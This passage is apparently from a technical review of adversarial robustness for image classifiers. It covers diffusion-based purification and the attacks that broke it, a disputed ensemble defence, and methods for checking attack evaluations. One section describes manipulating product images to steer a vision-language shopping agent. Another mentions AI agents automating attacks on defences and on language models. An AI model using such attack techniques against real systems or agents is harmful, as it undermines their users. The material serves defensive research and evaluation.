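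This isn't surprising, because older weights contribute less to the average with every step. The study used a decay rate of 0.999, and with batches of 128 images, CIFAR-10 training takes about 391 steps per epoch. If training collapses at epoch 74 of 110, about 14,000 steps follow. By the end, the robust weights from before the collapse make up 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ of the average, which is less than a millionth.

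The two 2023 papers on fast adversarial training deal with this by monitoring the training attack. Both compute the ratio

accuracy on attacked training images / accuracy on the same images unattacked

If a network classifies 90% of a clean batch correctly and 85% of the attacked batch, the ratio of attacked to clean accuracy is 0.94, which suggests that the attack is hardly working. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* leaves the current weights out of the average whenever this ratio exceeds a threshold, which was 0.82 in its main tests. The other paper instead reduces their share of the average as the ratio rises.

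In both cases, the averaged network remained robust to the end of training, with 46.5% and 46.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. The network being trained can still collapse, since the average doesn't influence training. The method works like automatic early stopping because it keeps a robust average and largely excludes what comes later. It scores about 1.5 points higher than ordinary averaging stopped at its best point.

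Averaging adds less to methods that are already stable. In the follow-up to FGSM-MEP, Jia and colleagues tested averaging with an adjusted momentum start, which gives less weight to gradients from failed attacks. Averaging raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.9% to 46.1% without the smoothness penalty, and from 49.0% to 49.5% with it.

The complete method did better on the 34-layer Wide ResNet, where it scored 53.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 50.1% for FGSM-MEP and 51.7% for PGD training. However, only the complete method used averaging. If averaging added the 1.41 points that Gowal and colleagues measured, PGD training would reach about 53.1%. This suggests that the one-step method achieved similar, rather than greater, robustness in about a quarter of the time, with clean accuracy nearly two points lower.

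### Momentum in the optimiser

Momentum is also part of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Instead of following only the latest gradient, it keeps a running total v:

v ← 0.9 · v + ∇L(θ)

θ ← θ − (learning rate) · v

If the gradient stays the same from batch to batch, v grows to ten times the gradient's size, and training moves faster in that direction. If the gradient keeps changing sign, its contributions to v mostly cancel. MI-FGSM uses the same idea, but applies it to the pixels instead of the weights.

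Most of the networks in this section were trained with a momentum of 0.9. Gowal and colleagues used a variant called Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient at the point where the running total is about to move the weights. The methods being compared generally share the same optimiser, so their results don't show whether its momentum affects robustness. PGD almost always fools ordinary networks trained with the same momentum, so optimiser momentum is not a defence by itself.

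## Purifying inputs with diffusion models, 2022 to 2026

The most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers were trained partly on images from diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. A diffusion model can also clean an image just before an ordinary classifier labels it. This is a preprocessing defence, like JPEG compression or Defense-GAN, but with a much better model of what photographs look like. The best-known version, DiffPure, scored 70.64% in its designers' tests, about five points above the best comparable adversarially trained network. Better attacks have since lowered that to about 46%.

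### Burying the perturbation in noise

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built DiffPure from an existing diffusion model and an existing classifier. It works in three steps:

1. Mix the image with Gaussian noise: √α · image + √(1 − α) · noise.
2. Run the diffusion model's denoising process from that noise level down to zero, usually in 100 small steps. At each step, the model estimates the noise in the picture, removes some of it and adds a little fresh noise.
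3. Classify the result.

With the usual settings for CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9. Diffusion models normally put brightness on a scale from −1 to 1, where this noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, or roughly 40 brightness levels out of 255. Attackers are usually limited to changing each value by at most 8 levels, so the noise is much larger than the attack.

The noise also obscures real detail. A dog's outline survives, but the texture of its fur may not, and the diffusion model fills in something plausible. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise makes attacked images, as a group, steadily more like natural ones, but too much noise changes what the purified image shows. When they reduced the noise setting by a quarter, clean accuracy rose from 89.0% to 91.0%, while accuracy under a BPDA attack fell from 81.4% to 77.4%.

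DiffPure needs no retraining of the classifier, and its designer doesn't have to choose an attack to train against. Adversarial training requires both.

### A gradient through a hundred steps

A white-box attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the original pixels, which must be computed back through all 100 denoising steps. Each step is a full pass through a large network. Standard software stores the internal values of every pass until it has computed the gradient, so memory use grows with the number of steps and soon exceeds the processor's capacity.

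Every run also uses fresh random noise, so the attacker has to average gradients over many runs (EOT). An attack with 200 steps and 20 runs per step makes 400,000 forward passes through the diffusion model for each image, and nearly as many backward passes. Researchers therefore test on about 500 or fewer of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. With 500 images, sampling error alone is about two percentage points.

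BPDA avoids the long calculation but works poorly against diffusion models. Researchers have used three other methods. The adjoint method runs the denoising process backwards by solving a second equation, which needs almost no memory but accumulates numerical errors. The surrogate method removes the same amount of noise in far fewer steps and computes the gradient through those. Checkpointing stores only the image after each step and recomputes everything else when the gradient calculation reaches it, which gives the exact gradient with little memory but takes about twice as long.

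### From 71% to 46%

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure using the adjoint method with AutoAttack. A version with no randomness in the denoising steps scored 39.86%, compared with 70.64% for the standard version. They took this as evidence that randomness strengthens the defence, but it could also mean that their attack worked poorly against randomness.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that DiffPure's measured robustness depended heavily on how the attack computed gradients. Under PGD, its accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. The choice of attack also mattered, with accuracy at 63.60% under AutoAttack. They therefore recommend PGD with averaged gradients for evaluating diffusion-based purification.

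Three later studies used exact gradients. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measured 45.83% and found that doubling either the attack steps or the runs per step made no real difference. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024), presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, measured 48.05% with only ten attack steps. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) measured 45.69%.

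All the figures in the table are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with one random purification of each finished adversarial image.

| Test of DiffPure | Images | Gradients | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 512 | Adjoint | AutoAttack, 20 runs per step | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 512 | Surrogate | PGD, 200 steps, 20 runs per step | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | 512 | Exact | PGD, 200 steps, 20 runs per step | 45.83% |
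| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | 256 | Exact | AutoAttack, 10 steps | 48.05% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | 510 | Exact | APGD, 100 steps, 20 runs per step | 45.69% |

The last four figures agree to within sampling error, although different teams measured them using two kinds of gradient. About 46% is therefore a fairly well-supported estimate for this scoring method, but it is still an upper bound.

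Whether a gradient is exact also depends on the code. Kassis and colleagues found faults in several earlier implementations of checkpointing. In one, rounding made the backward calculation use slightly different noise levels from the forward one. MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input image only to steer the denoising, had a worse problem. The steering itself uses a gradient, so an attacker needs a gradient of a gradient, which standard software doesn't compute by default. MimicDiffusion's reported robust accuracy was above 92%, but it fell to about 26% when that gradient was included, even with a majority vote over 128 runs.

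### One run, ten runs or a vote

Because purification is random, a classifier can label the same image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Suppose an adversarial image fools 10% of runs. A test with a single run will usually count it as correctly classified, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. If the defender takes a majority vote over ten runs, the answer will almost always be right.

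Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *DiffHammer* (2024), tested DiffPure ten times on each of 512 images. Under their attack, accuracy averaged 42.54% across runs, but only 22.66% of images were classified correctly in all ten. Without an attack, requiring all ten runs to be correct also lowered accuracy, from 90.98% to 76.56%.

Kassis and colleagues attacked 256 images using exact gradients. Only 17.19% of the images were still classified correctly in all ten runs, while a majority vote over the ten runs was correct for 39.45%.

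Averaging over more runs helps with natural images but not much with attacked ones. When Du and colleagues increased the number of runs from one to 50, clean accuracy rose from 89.00% to 93.33%, while accuracy under APGD fell from 45.69% to 42.75%. Most runs classify a natural image correctly, so averaging removes the occasional error. When an attack fools most runs, averaging produces the wrong answer more consistently.

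The right score depends on how people will use the system. If a login screen allows ten attempts, the defence has to succeed on all ten runs, because a single failure lets the attacker in. The single-run score is the relevant one for a system that accepts each image once. An adversarially trained network gives the same answer every time, so its robust accuracy is the same under either rule.

Careless scoring can also make a defence look weaker than it is. If an attack stops at the first image that fools one random run of the defence, some of its successes will be luck. *DiffAttack* (2023), which adds a loss at intermediate denoising steps, reportedly cut DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. When Du and colleagues repeated the attack and tested the finished images on fresh runs, accuracy was 55.49% with one run and 61.57% with 50.

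### Do all runs share a weakness?

DiffHammer's designers argue that averaging gradients over runs can mislead an attacker when the runs have conflicting weaknesses, as it can with randomised ensembles. DiffHammer estimates which runs share a weakness and gives those runs most of the weight. It also saves time by sending the combined gradient back through one run instead of ten. Against their version of ordinary PGD, DiffPure averaged 52.73% accuracy, about ten points higher than against DiffHammer.

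Kassis and colleagues argue that attackers don't need this. They point out that the diffusion model is itself a neural network with exploitable errors, and prove that an ordinary attack with correct gradients steers it towards images that the classifier misclassifies. When they gave DiffHammer and ordinary AutoAttack the same corrected gradients, accuracy under the majority vote was 38.28% and 39.45% respectively, a difference of three images.

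That settles the question for voting but not for repeated attempts. In the same experiment, 10.16% of images survived all ten runs under DiffHammer and 17.19% under the ordinary attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to chance, although the difference here was 18 of 256 images. Against a second purifier, GDMP, the two attacks were about equal across ten runs and the ordinary one was clearly stronger under voting, so a careful tester would run both.

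Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which random noise hides less well. It limits the changes by a measure of how different two images look to people, rather than by a fixed amount per pixel, so its results aren't comparable with those at 8/255. Against a majority vote over 128 runs, the attack left DiffPure with about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It was just as effective when the classifier behind the purifier was adversarially trained. *TARO* (2026) confirms that standard diffusion purifiers fall to 0.0% under this attack, and reports that its own purifier stays substantially more robust.

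### How much is randomness and how much is compression

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that DiffPure moves attacked images further from the originals rather than closer to them. On CIFAR-10, the Euclidean distance from the original rose on average from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how purifiers respond to small changes and likewise concluded that they rarely reverse a perturbation and mostly weaken or redirect it.

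Liu and Wei measured separately how the random noise and the input image affect a purifier's output. When they purified the same image many times with different noise, the results were typically 3.28 from their common centre. When they fixed the noise and purified many slightly different versions of an image, the distance from the centre shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. So for any one draw of the noise, the purifier shrinks differences between inputs, but the draw itself changes the output far more than the attacker does.

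*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu and Wei, 2024) attributes most of DiffPure's success to randomness and counts only the compression as real robustness. To measure that part, a tester tells the attacker which random numbers the purifier will use, which turns the defence into a fixed function. The paper reports that DiffPure's accuracy was 16.8% in a test of this kind. Its accuracy under ordinary attacks was 46%, which suggests that compression provides a little over a third of the measured robustness and randomness the rest.

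It is less clear whether the part of the robustness that comes from randomness is an illusion. Liu and Wei call it gradient masking, because attackers follow a poor direction even after averaging over many runs. But a real attacker must choose an image before the purifier draws its noise. A change that works for one known draw may fail for most others, and there may be no single change that works for nearly all of them. In that case, randomness gives real protection against an attacker with one attempt. The test with known noise gives the attacker information that a well-run system would keep secret, so the true figure for a single attempt could be well above 16.8%.

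Compression may also explain why DiffPure has held up better against smaller changes. When the Euclidean length of the change was limited to 0.5, its designers reported 78.58% accuracy. Du and colleagues still measured 70.00% with one run and 77.65% with 50. Compression to a quarter reduces a change of length 0.5 to about 0.12 and a typical 8/255 attack to about 0.26. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner needed an average length of 0.169, between these two values, to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and an attacker can look for directions that compress less than average.

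### FlowPure and attackers who don't know

Other purifiers are trained directly on attacked images. Li and colleagues retrained DiffPure's diffusion model so that denoising an attacked image would recover the clean original, and reported an average gain of 4.4 points over DiffPure. The gain did not hold in a later comparison under a different attack, DiffHammer, where their purifier averaged 32.35% and DiffPure 40.64%.

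That comparison comes from Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPure*. Their purifier uses flow matching, which trains a network to move one kind of image to another along straight lines. If x₀ is an attacked image and x₁ the clean one, the network sees points between them,

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

and learns to output the direction x₁ − x₀. If the attack raised a pixel value from 0.50 to 0.53, the network should learn to lower it by 0.03. To purify an image, FlowPure follows the predicted direction in a series of small steps. This version adds no noise, so it doesn't have to destroy detail. A second version starts by adding noise, as DiffPure does, and adds more between steps.

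The table shows average accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if all ten runs classify it correctly. The DiffHammer tests used 512 images and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Purifier | No attack | PGD, attacker unaware of the purifier | DiffHammer, average run | DiffHammer, all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.99% | 89.10% | 40.64% | 17.70% |
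| FlowPure, trained on PGD images | 96.00% | 92.23% | 1.17% | 1.17% |
| FlowPure, with noise | 89.60% | 88.81% | 43.12% | 21.87% |

The version without noise works extremely well against an attacker who doesn't know about it but is nearly useless against one who does. The version with noise beats DiffPure by 2.5 points on average across runs. The lead is small given that results varied by about 1.4 points between repeats, but this version also scored higher than DiffPure at a range of noise levels.

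Collaert and colleagues concede that no purifier they tested offers meaningful protection against an attacker with full access, and that adversarial training does better there. They argue that researchers should pay more attention to attackers who have a copy of the classifier but don't know about the purifier. This situation is realistic because many companies build on publicly available models. But the protection ends once attackers guess that a purifier is present, because they can then train or download a similar one and attack through it.

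### What is left, and what it costs

DiffPure's 46% is close to the 44.04% that Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network achieves under AutoAttack, and far below the 2024 record holder's 73.71%. On ImageNet at 4/255, Du and colleagues measured 24% for DiffPure with a ResNet-50 classifier, compared with the 40.93% its designers had reported. Du and colleagues used only 100 images, so their 24% could be off by several points.

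Putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained network doesn't seem to help either, although Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination was more robust than the purifier or the network alone. In the DiffHammer study, adding DiffPure lowered a TRADES network's robust accuracy from 53.1% to an average of 49.3% per run, and only about a third of images were classified correctly on all ten runs. The purifier's random changes probably push some images into regions where the robust network is less reliable.

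Purification also requires a lot of computation for each image. The standard version of DiffPure makes 100 passes through the diffusion model per image, which its designers acknowledged is too slow for real-time use. Averaging over 50 runs takes 5,000 passes. Adversarial training is also computationally intensive, but that work is done before the system is in use, and afterwards each image needs only one pass through the classifier.

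Most of the denoising steps may be unnecessary. Li and colleagues tested a denoising method that adds no fresh noise during the process. With a single step, accuracy was 91.80% on clean images and 41.41% under attack, compared with 90.49% and 45.83% for the standard 100 steps.

### Purifying what AI agents see

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026), Lin, Guo and colleagues tested purifiers on an AI agent that reads images and acts on them. In one task, the agent had to choose the product a user had asked for from five on a web page. The attacker altered the photo of a wrong product so that the agent would pick it. The attacker knew the agent's model, Qwen3-VL-8B, but not the purifier. The budget was 64/255, large enough for people to notice the change but still recognise the products.

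The researchers prepared eight altered photos for each of 60 pages and counted a page as correct only if the agent resisted all eight. A purifier called Divide-and-Conquer, cut down to four passes through the diffusion model, let the agent get 85.0% of the pages right and lowered its accuracy on unaltered pages by 3.0 points. No setting of JPEG compression, coarser colours or added noise scored above 40.0% without lowering accuracy on unaltered pages by more than 3.0 points. Very strong JPEG compression reached 68.3%, but lowered that accuracy by 7.5 points.

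The comparison somewhat favours the diffusion model, because the attacker had designed three of the eight photos to survive JPEG compression, resizing, noise and blurring, but none to survive diffusion. In a separate test on photographs containing text, at a budget of 8/255, accuracy behind one JPEG setting fell from 70.6% to 58.5% when the attacker prepared for a wider range of compression levels. Lin and colleagues list resistance to attackers who know the defence as a separate requirement for any purifier in front of an agent.

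Details that hardly matter on CIFAR-10 mattered here. Most diffusion purifiers first shrink an image to 256×256 pixels, which makes small text unreadable. On questions about text in photographs, the shrinking lowered the agent's accuracy by 35.7 points even without an attack. Purifying the full-size image in overlapping tiles reduced the loss to 10.8 points with the average of four runs and to 4.0 points with a vote over 20 runs. Each run took about 1.4 seconds, so the 20-run vote adds nearly half a minute per image if the runs are done one after another. The same purifier with its original 200 denoising steps took about a minute per run.

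## Since 2024: a disputed ensemble defence and the testing of attacks

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, without adversarial training. Other researchers soon attacked the defence and reported that accuracy fell to 4%. Their attack had mistakenly exceeded this limit, and the corrected figure is about 11%. The defence still lost most of its claimed robustness, but the error showed that attacks need testing as well as defences.

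### One network used as an ensemble

The ensembles of 2019 and 2020 combined separate networks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built most of theirs from one network, a 152-layer ResNet that they adapted from ImageNet to CIFAR.

The network receives several copies of the image at once. The system shrinks the 32×32 image to 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels, then enlarges these copies to the original size and stacks them with a full-resolution copy. It adds random noise to each copy and slightly changes its position, contrast and colour. The idea came from human vision, in which the eye constantly makes tiny movements and sees most of a scene at low resolution.

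The system also takes predictions from many of the network's layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple classifier on the values in each hidden layer. When an attack made the whole network mistake a dog for a car, most of these classifiers still predicted "dog", and only those on the last few layers were wrong. But an attacker who knows the defence can attack all the layers together, and ADP had already shown that low transfer between members gives little protection against such an attack.

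An algorithm called CrossMax combines the layers' predictions:

1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. Use the median of each class's remaining scores as its final score. (For layers of unequal quality, the released code uses the third-highest score instead.)

In the invented example below, an attacker has fooled only layer C.

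| | Dog | Cat | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer B | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Layer C | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| **Ordinary average** | 3.3 | 2.3 | **4.3** |
| Layer A after steps 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Layer B after steps 1 and 2 | 0 | −2 | −5 |
| Layer C after steps 1 and 2 | −11 | −9 | 0 |
| **CrossMax (median)** | **0** | −2 | −3 |

Layer C's extreme score for "truck" decides the ordinary average, but it has little influence on the median.

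The same arithmetic can hide gradients. In this example, the final score for "dog" is exactly 0 as long as two of the three layers rank "dog" first, so a tiny change to the pixels doesn't affect it. The final score for "truck" comes from layer A, so its gradient gives the attacker no information about layer B. The layer supplying a class's score keeps changing during an attack, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw as an advantage. A similar constant change of winners had masked the gradients in k-Winners-Take-All networks.

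In one of their early tests, they combined ten ordinary networks and attacked them at 4/255. Accuracy was 22% with both subtractions in the order above, but 4% or lower with one subtraction, neither, or both in reverse order. The ten networks were equally vulnerable in every case, so the 22% now looks like a warning that the attack may have worked less well against one way of combining their scores.

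### Why the evidence looked good

The table shows the accuracy that Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported under the version of AutoAttack designed for randomised defences.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| With CrossMax across layers | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three such networks combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| The same, with light adversarial training | 78.1% | 51.3% |
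| Best RobustBench model at the time | 73.7% | 42.7% |

The CIFAR-10 results for the new defence come from only 128 images, so sampling error alone is about four percentage points. The scores also seem to come from rerunning the defence on the finished adversarial images with new random choices. AutoAttack's own figure for the three combined networks on CIFAR-100 was 37.3%, below the previous record.

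The gradients seemed to be stronger evidence. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started with a plain grey image and repeatedly changed it to raise the network's score for "apple". The result looked like an apple to people, whereas the same procedure on an ordinary network produces something like noise. An attack with a very large perturbation budget of 128/255 turned a photograph of a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle.

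This was encouraging because a gradient that can be used to draw an apple contains useful information, which made gradient masking seem less likely, and because researchers knew that adversarially trained networks tend to have similar gradients. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed the general hypothesis that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people.

But even if robust models have meaningful gradients, a model with meaningful gradients isn't necessarily robust. Another experiment in the same paper counts against the hypothesis. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked ordinary ImageNet classifiers using changes built from patterns at many resolutions, and again got recognisable pictures. Those classifiers weren't especially robust, so the pictures probably came largely from using several resolutions. And a gradient that leads to a picture of an apple over hundreds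 of steps with a huge budget may still be a poor guide for an attack limited to changes of 8/255.

### The first attack

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, attacked the defence using its public code. The strongest versions were not public, so the models they attacked had lower accuracy to begin with. Their CIFAR-10 model scored 88.9% on clean images and 61.8% under AutoAttack, and their CIFAR-100 model scored 64.1% and 47.9%.

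They plotted the loss around an image and found large spikes, which make it hard for a gradient attack to find a useful direction. The loss surface became much smoother when they held the random choices constant. Averaging over many random choices removed most of the large spikes but left small ones.

They then built up an attack in stages:

1. They ran PGD against the complete defence for 500 steps.
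2. They replaced CrossMax with an ordinary average, attacked that version, and tested the resulting images on the real defence.
3. They averaged the gradients over the random choices (EOT), as in the attack on ME-Net.
4. They continued the attack from these images with CrossMax back in place, and repeated this over several rounds.

The second stage resembles BPDA, because the attacker removes the part that spoils the gradients and relies on the resulting images to still fool the classifier when that part is restored. This stage cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 54.0% to 32.6%, which is good evidence that CrossMax had been masking gradients. After all four stages, the reported accuracy was 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100.

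### The broken budget

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that many of these images had changed by far more than 8/255. In each round, the code kept every pixel within 8 levels of that round's starting image, but each round after the first started from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph.

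A pixel value that starts at 100 can rise to 108 in the first round, 116 in the second and 124 in the third. Fort measured maximum changes of about 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 levels after two, three and four rounds. The default was 20 rounds, which allowed changes of up to 160 levels. One of the images he published had changed by 83 levels, and the noise was obvious.

Fort found the error shortly before the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. Zhang confirmed it by email, and Tramèr, the senior member of the team, apologised publicly two days later. The team then corrected the paper. The table compares the two versions' results on CIFAR-10.

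| Attack | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Images made without CrossMax | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| Gradients averaged as well | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Complete attack | 3.5% | 11.3% |

The corrected attack left 13.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

The mistake affected only the final stage. The earlier stages had already cut accuracy by more than half, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the faulty code. The exact figure of 11.3% is less certain, because Zhang and colleagues tested only 100 images, which gives a sampling error of about three points.

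Fort maintains that the defence has real, if limited, robustness. In his January 2025 note, he reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under his own attack, which stayed within the budget. This doesn't contradict the 13.8%, because he used a stronger version of the defence that combines predictions from 54 layers. He gave few details of the attack, and a better one could lower the figure. An ordinary network's accuracy falls to about zero at this budget, so some robustness may well remain, but 20% is less than half of the 48% originally claimed.

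Fort also argued that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures of the defence because they change what people see. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of possible classes. Most people agreed with the network's wrong answers, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. Two selected images with a restricted choice of answers are weak evidence, but the effect does exist. In Bartoldson and colleagues' tests, attacks made about 7% of CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable or misleading to people. If the share is similar here, it can explain only a small part of the fall from 61.8% to 11.3%.

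### Planting adversarial examples

A failed attack can mean that the defence is robust or that the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a way to tell the difference, which is to run the attack on a modified network that is certain to have adversarial examples. For each test image, the tester does the following:

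1. Keep the whole defended network except its last layer.
2. Generate random variants of the image, some well inside the budget and some at its edge.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original image and the inner variants in one class and the edge variants in another.
4. Run the original attack and record whether it finds an image within the budget that the network puts in the second class.

If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every edge variant is an adversarial example for the original image, so an attack that finds none has missed examples that exist. Zimmermann and colleagues require an attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. They also try random guessing, because the test shows little if guessing works just as well.

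An attack on a defence with a detector needs two tests. The attack must find a planted image that the detector accepts in one test and a planted image that it rejects in the other. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one test by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied their method to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 failed. Nobody had previously broken two of the defences, and the test led to a successful attack on each:

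- One defence's attack succeeded on only 4% of the planted examples. The network had kept updating some of its internal statistics during the attack. With this fixed and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the attack found every planted example, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.
- A detector's original attack had ignored the detector and scored 26% and 63% on the two tests. An attack that also imitated the hidden-layer values of a natural image scored 99%. It cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

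The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In the evaluation of EMPIR, the ensemble with mixed numerical precision, the attack pushed images away from the class the network predicted rather than the true class. If the network had mistaken a dog for a cat, the attack could turn the answer back into "dog" and raise the measured accuracy. The test can't reveal this mistake because the modified network always classifies the original image correctly. In the other evaluation, random guessing found more than 75% of the planted examples, so the test was too easy.

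Zhang and colleagues ran the test on the original evaluation of Ensemble everything everywhere. The attack passed only 60% of the time, so the test could have raised serious doubts about the claimed robustness before anyone designed a better attack.

### Checking the budget

Testers can use planted examples to detect attacks that are too weak. An attack that exceeds its perturbation budget, as Zhang and colleagues' did, will find these examples easily, so testers also have to measure how much the attack changes the images.

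A separate script can check an attack's results by loading the original photographs and the finished adversarial images, rejecting any image in which a pixel value has changed by more than 8 levels, and running the rest through the defence. The script should share no code with the attack. Zhang and colleagues' PGD code enforced a limit of 8 levels, but it measured the change from the wrong image. The corrected paper discusses both the bug and this kind of separate check.

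### Canaries in the training data

Jung and Szyller also used planted examples, but to test the defence instead of the attack. These examples, which they call canaries, are falsely labelled training images that they attacked with PGD.

To choose the images, Jung and Szyller first train a reference network on correct labels. For each image, they compute

(true class's lead over the runner-up) − ε × (sum of the absolute values of the lead's gradient)

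This estimates how small an attacker could make the lead if the network were linear, as in the "dog" and "truck" example at the start of this report. The images with the lowest estimates get the runner-up as their false label.

Networks that score similarly in standard tests can differ on canaries. With 1% of the labels changed, three kinds of adversarial training gave robust accuracies between 49.8% and 52.7%. PGD restored the original label for 91% of the learned canaries with the original adversarial training method, 89% with MART and 64% with TRADES. The comparison is imperfect because the three networks had learned 67%, 81% and 98% of the false labels, respectively, so each percentage covers a different set of images.

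Jung and Szyller also tested randomised smoothing. The average certified length was 0.449 for ordinary images but only 0.061 for canaries. No attack succeeded within a certified length, as expected from the proof.

A canary isn't guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the budget. If PGD can't restore its label, the network may be robust around that input, so canaries can't replace the test by Zimmermann and colleagues.

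### Can AI agents do the testing?

An adaptive attack takes an expert's time, which is one reason many defences never get an independent test. *AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 benchmark, measures how much of this work language-model agents can do. The agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions within the perturbation budget.

Of the benchmark's 75 defences, 24 come from a self-study course that rewrote published defences in simple, readable code, and the other 51 use real research code. The designers found 211 suitable papers with public code but could run the code from only 46, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions.

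A defence counts as broken if its accuracy under attack is less than half its clean accuracy. This is a fairly low bar. The public model that Mądry and colleagues released in 2017 would only just pass, with 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% under AutoAttack.

In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercise-style defences but only 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%, respectively. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost as well on the exercises, with 75%, but broke 13% of the real defences. Results on simplified code are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will do on a researcher's actual code.

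Many of the failures had more to do with programming than with attack design. An earlier version of the benchmark tracked Claude 3.7 Sonnet through four stages on the 51 real defences:

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence in a usable form | 31 |
| Compute gradients through it | 22 |
| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Carry out a working multi-step attack | 11 |

The agent never got 20 of the defences running in a usable form, and it failed to compute gradients through another nine. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. The agents also failed at attack design. When a defence masked its gradients, they could take steps that made no progress, and they never found the right fix.

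The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. An agent that succeeds only sometimes could therefore still be a useful first check, although a failed attempt gives almost no information about the defence.

Nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models. The newest model in the benchmark's public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Current agents are much better at programming, so they would probably break considerably more of the real defences. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents designed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and argues that any new defence should at least be tested against such automated search.

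### The oscillatory-learning claim

In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reported 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 50.44% on CIFAR-100. Both figures are higher than the best on RobustBench, although the tests differ because this defence is randomised. Training used about 1/358 of the computation needed for the 2024 record holder.

The method, called oscillatory predictive learning, replaces ordinary units with artificial oscillators. Each is an arrow of fixed length that rotates in response to the image and to neighbouring arrows. If an attack disturbs a few arrows, their neighbours should turn them back into alignment. Before learning labels, the network learns to predict its internal description of one altered view of an image from its description of another.

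The oscillators seem to matter most. Under AutoAttack, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.31%, and adding only the predictive training gave 0.17%. Oscillators without this training scored 65.0%, and the two together scored 76.6%.

Some of the paper's checks are reassuring. PGD with 100 steps and five restarts reduced accuracy to 76.1%, close to the AutoAttack result. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was weaker than the gradient attacks, as expected if the gradients are useful. In one comparison, a version without randomness scored 76.8%, so randomness is probably not the main source of the measured robustness.

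The transfer test is much less reassuring. Adversarial images made on a ResNet-50 reduced accuracy from 86.8% to 70.59%, six points lower than the white-box attack did. A transfer attack that does more damage than a white-box attack is a classic sign of gradient masking, and this result is especially suspicious because the ResNet-50 has a completely different design. Images made on an ordinarily trained copy of Mądry and colleagues' network had lowered that network's accuracy by only about one point, compared with 16 points here.

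The paper acknowledges that stronger adaptive attacks may lower its figure further. It also compares the method with DiffPure's 71.29% under AutoAttack, although better attacks have since reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 46%.

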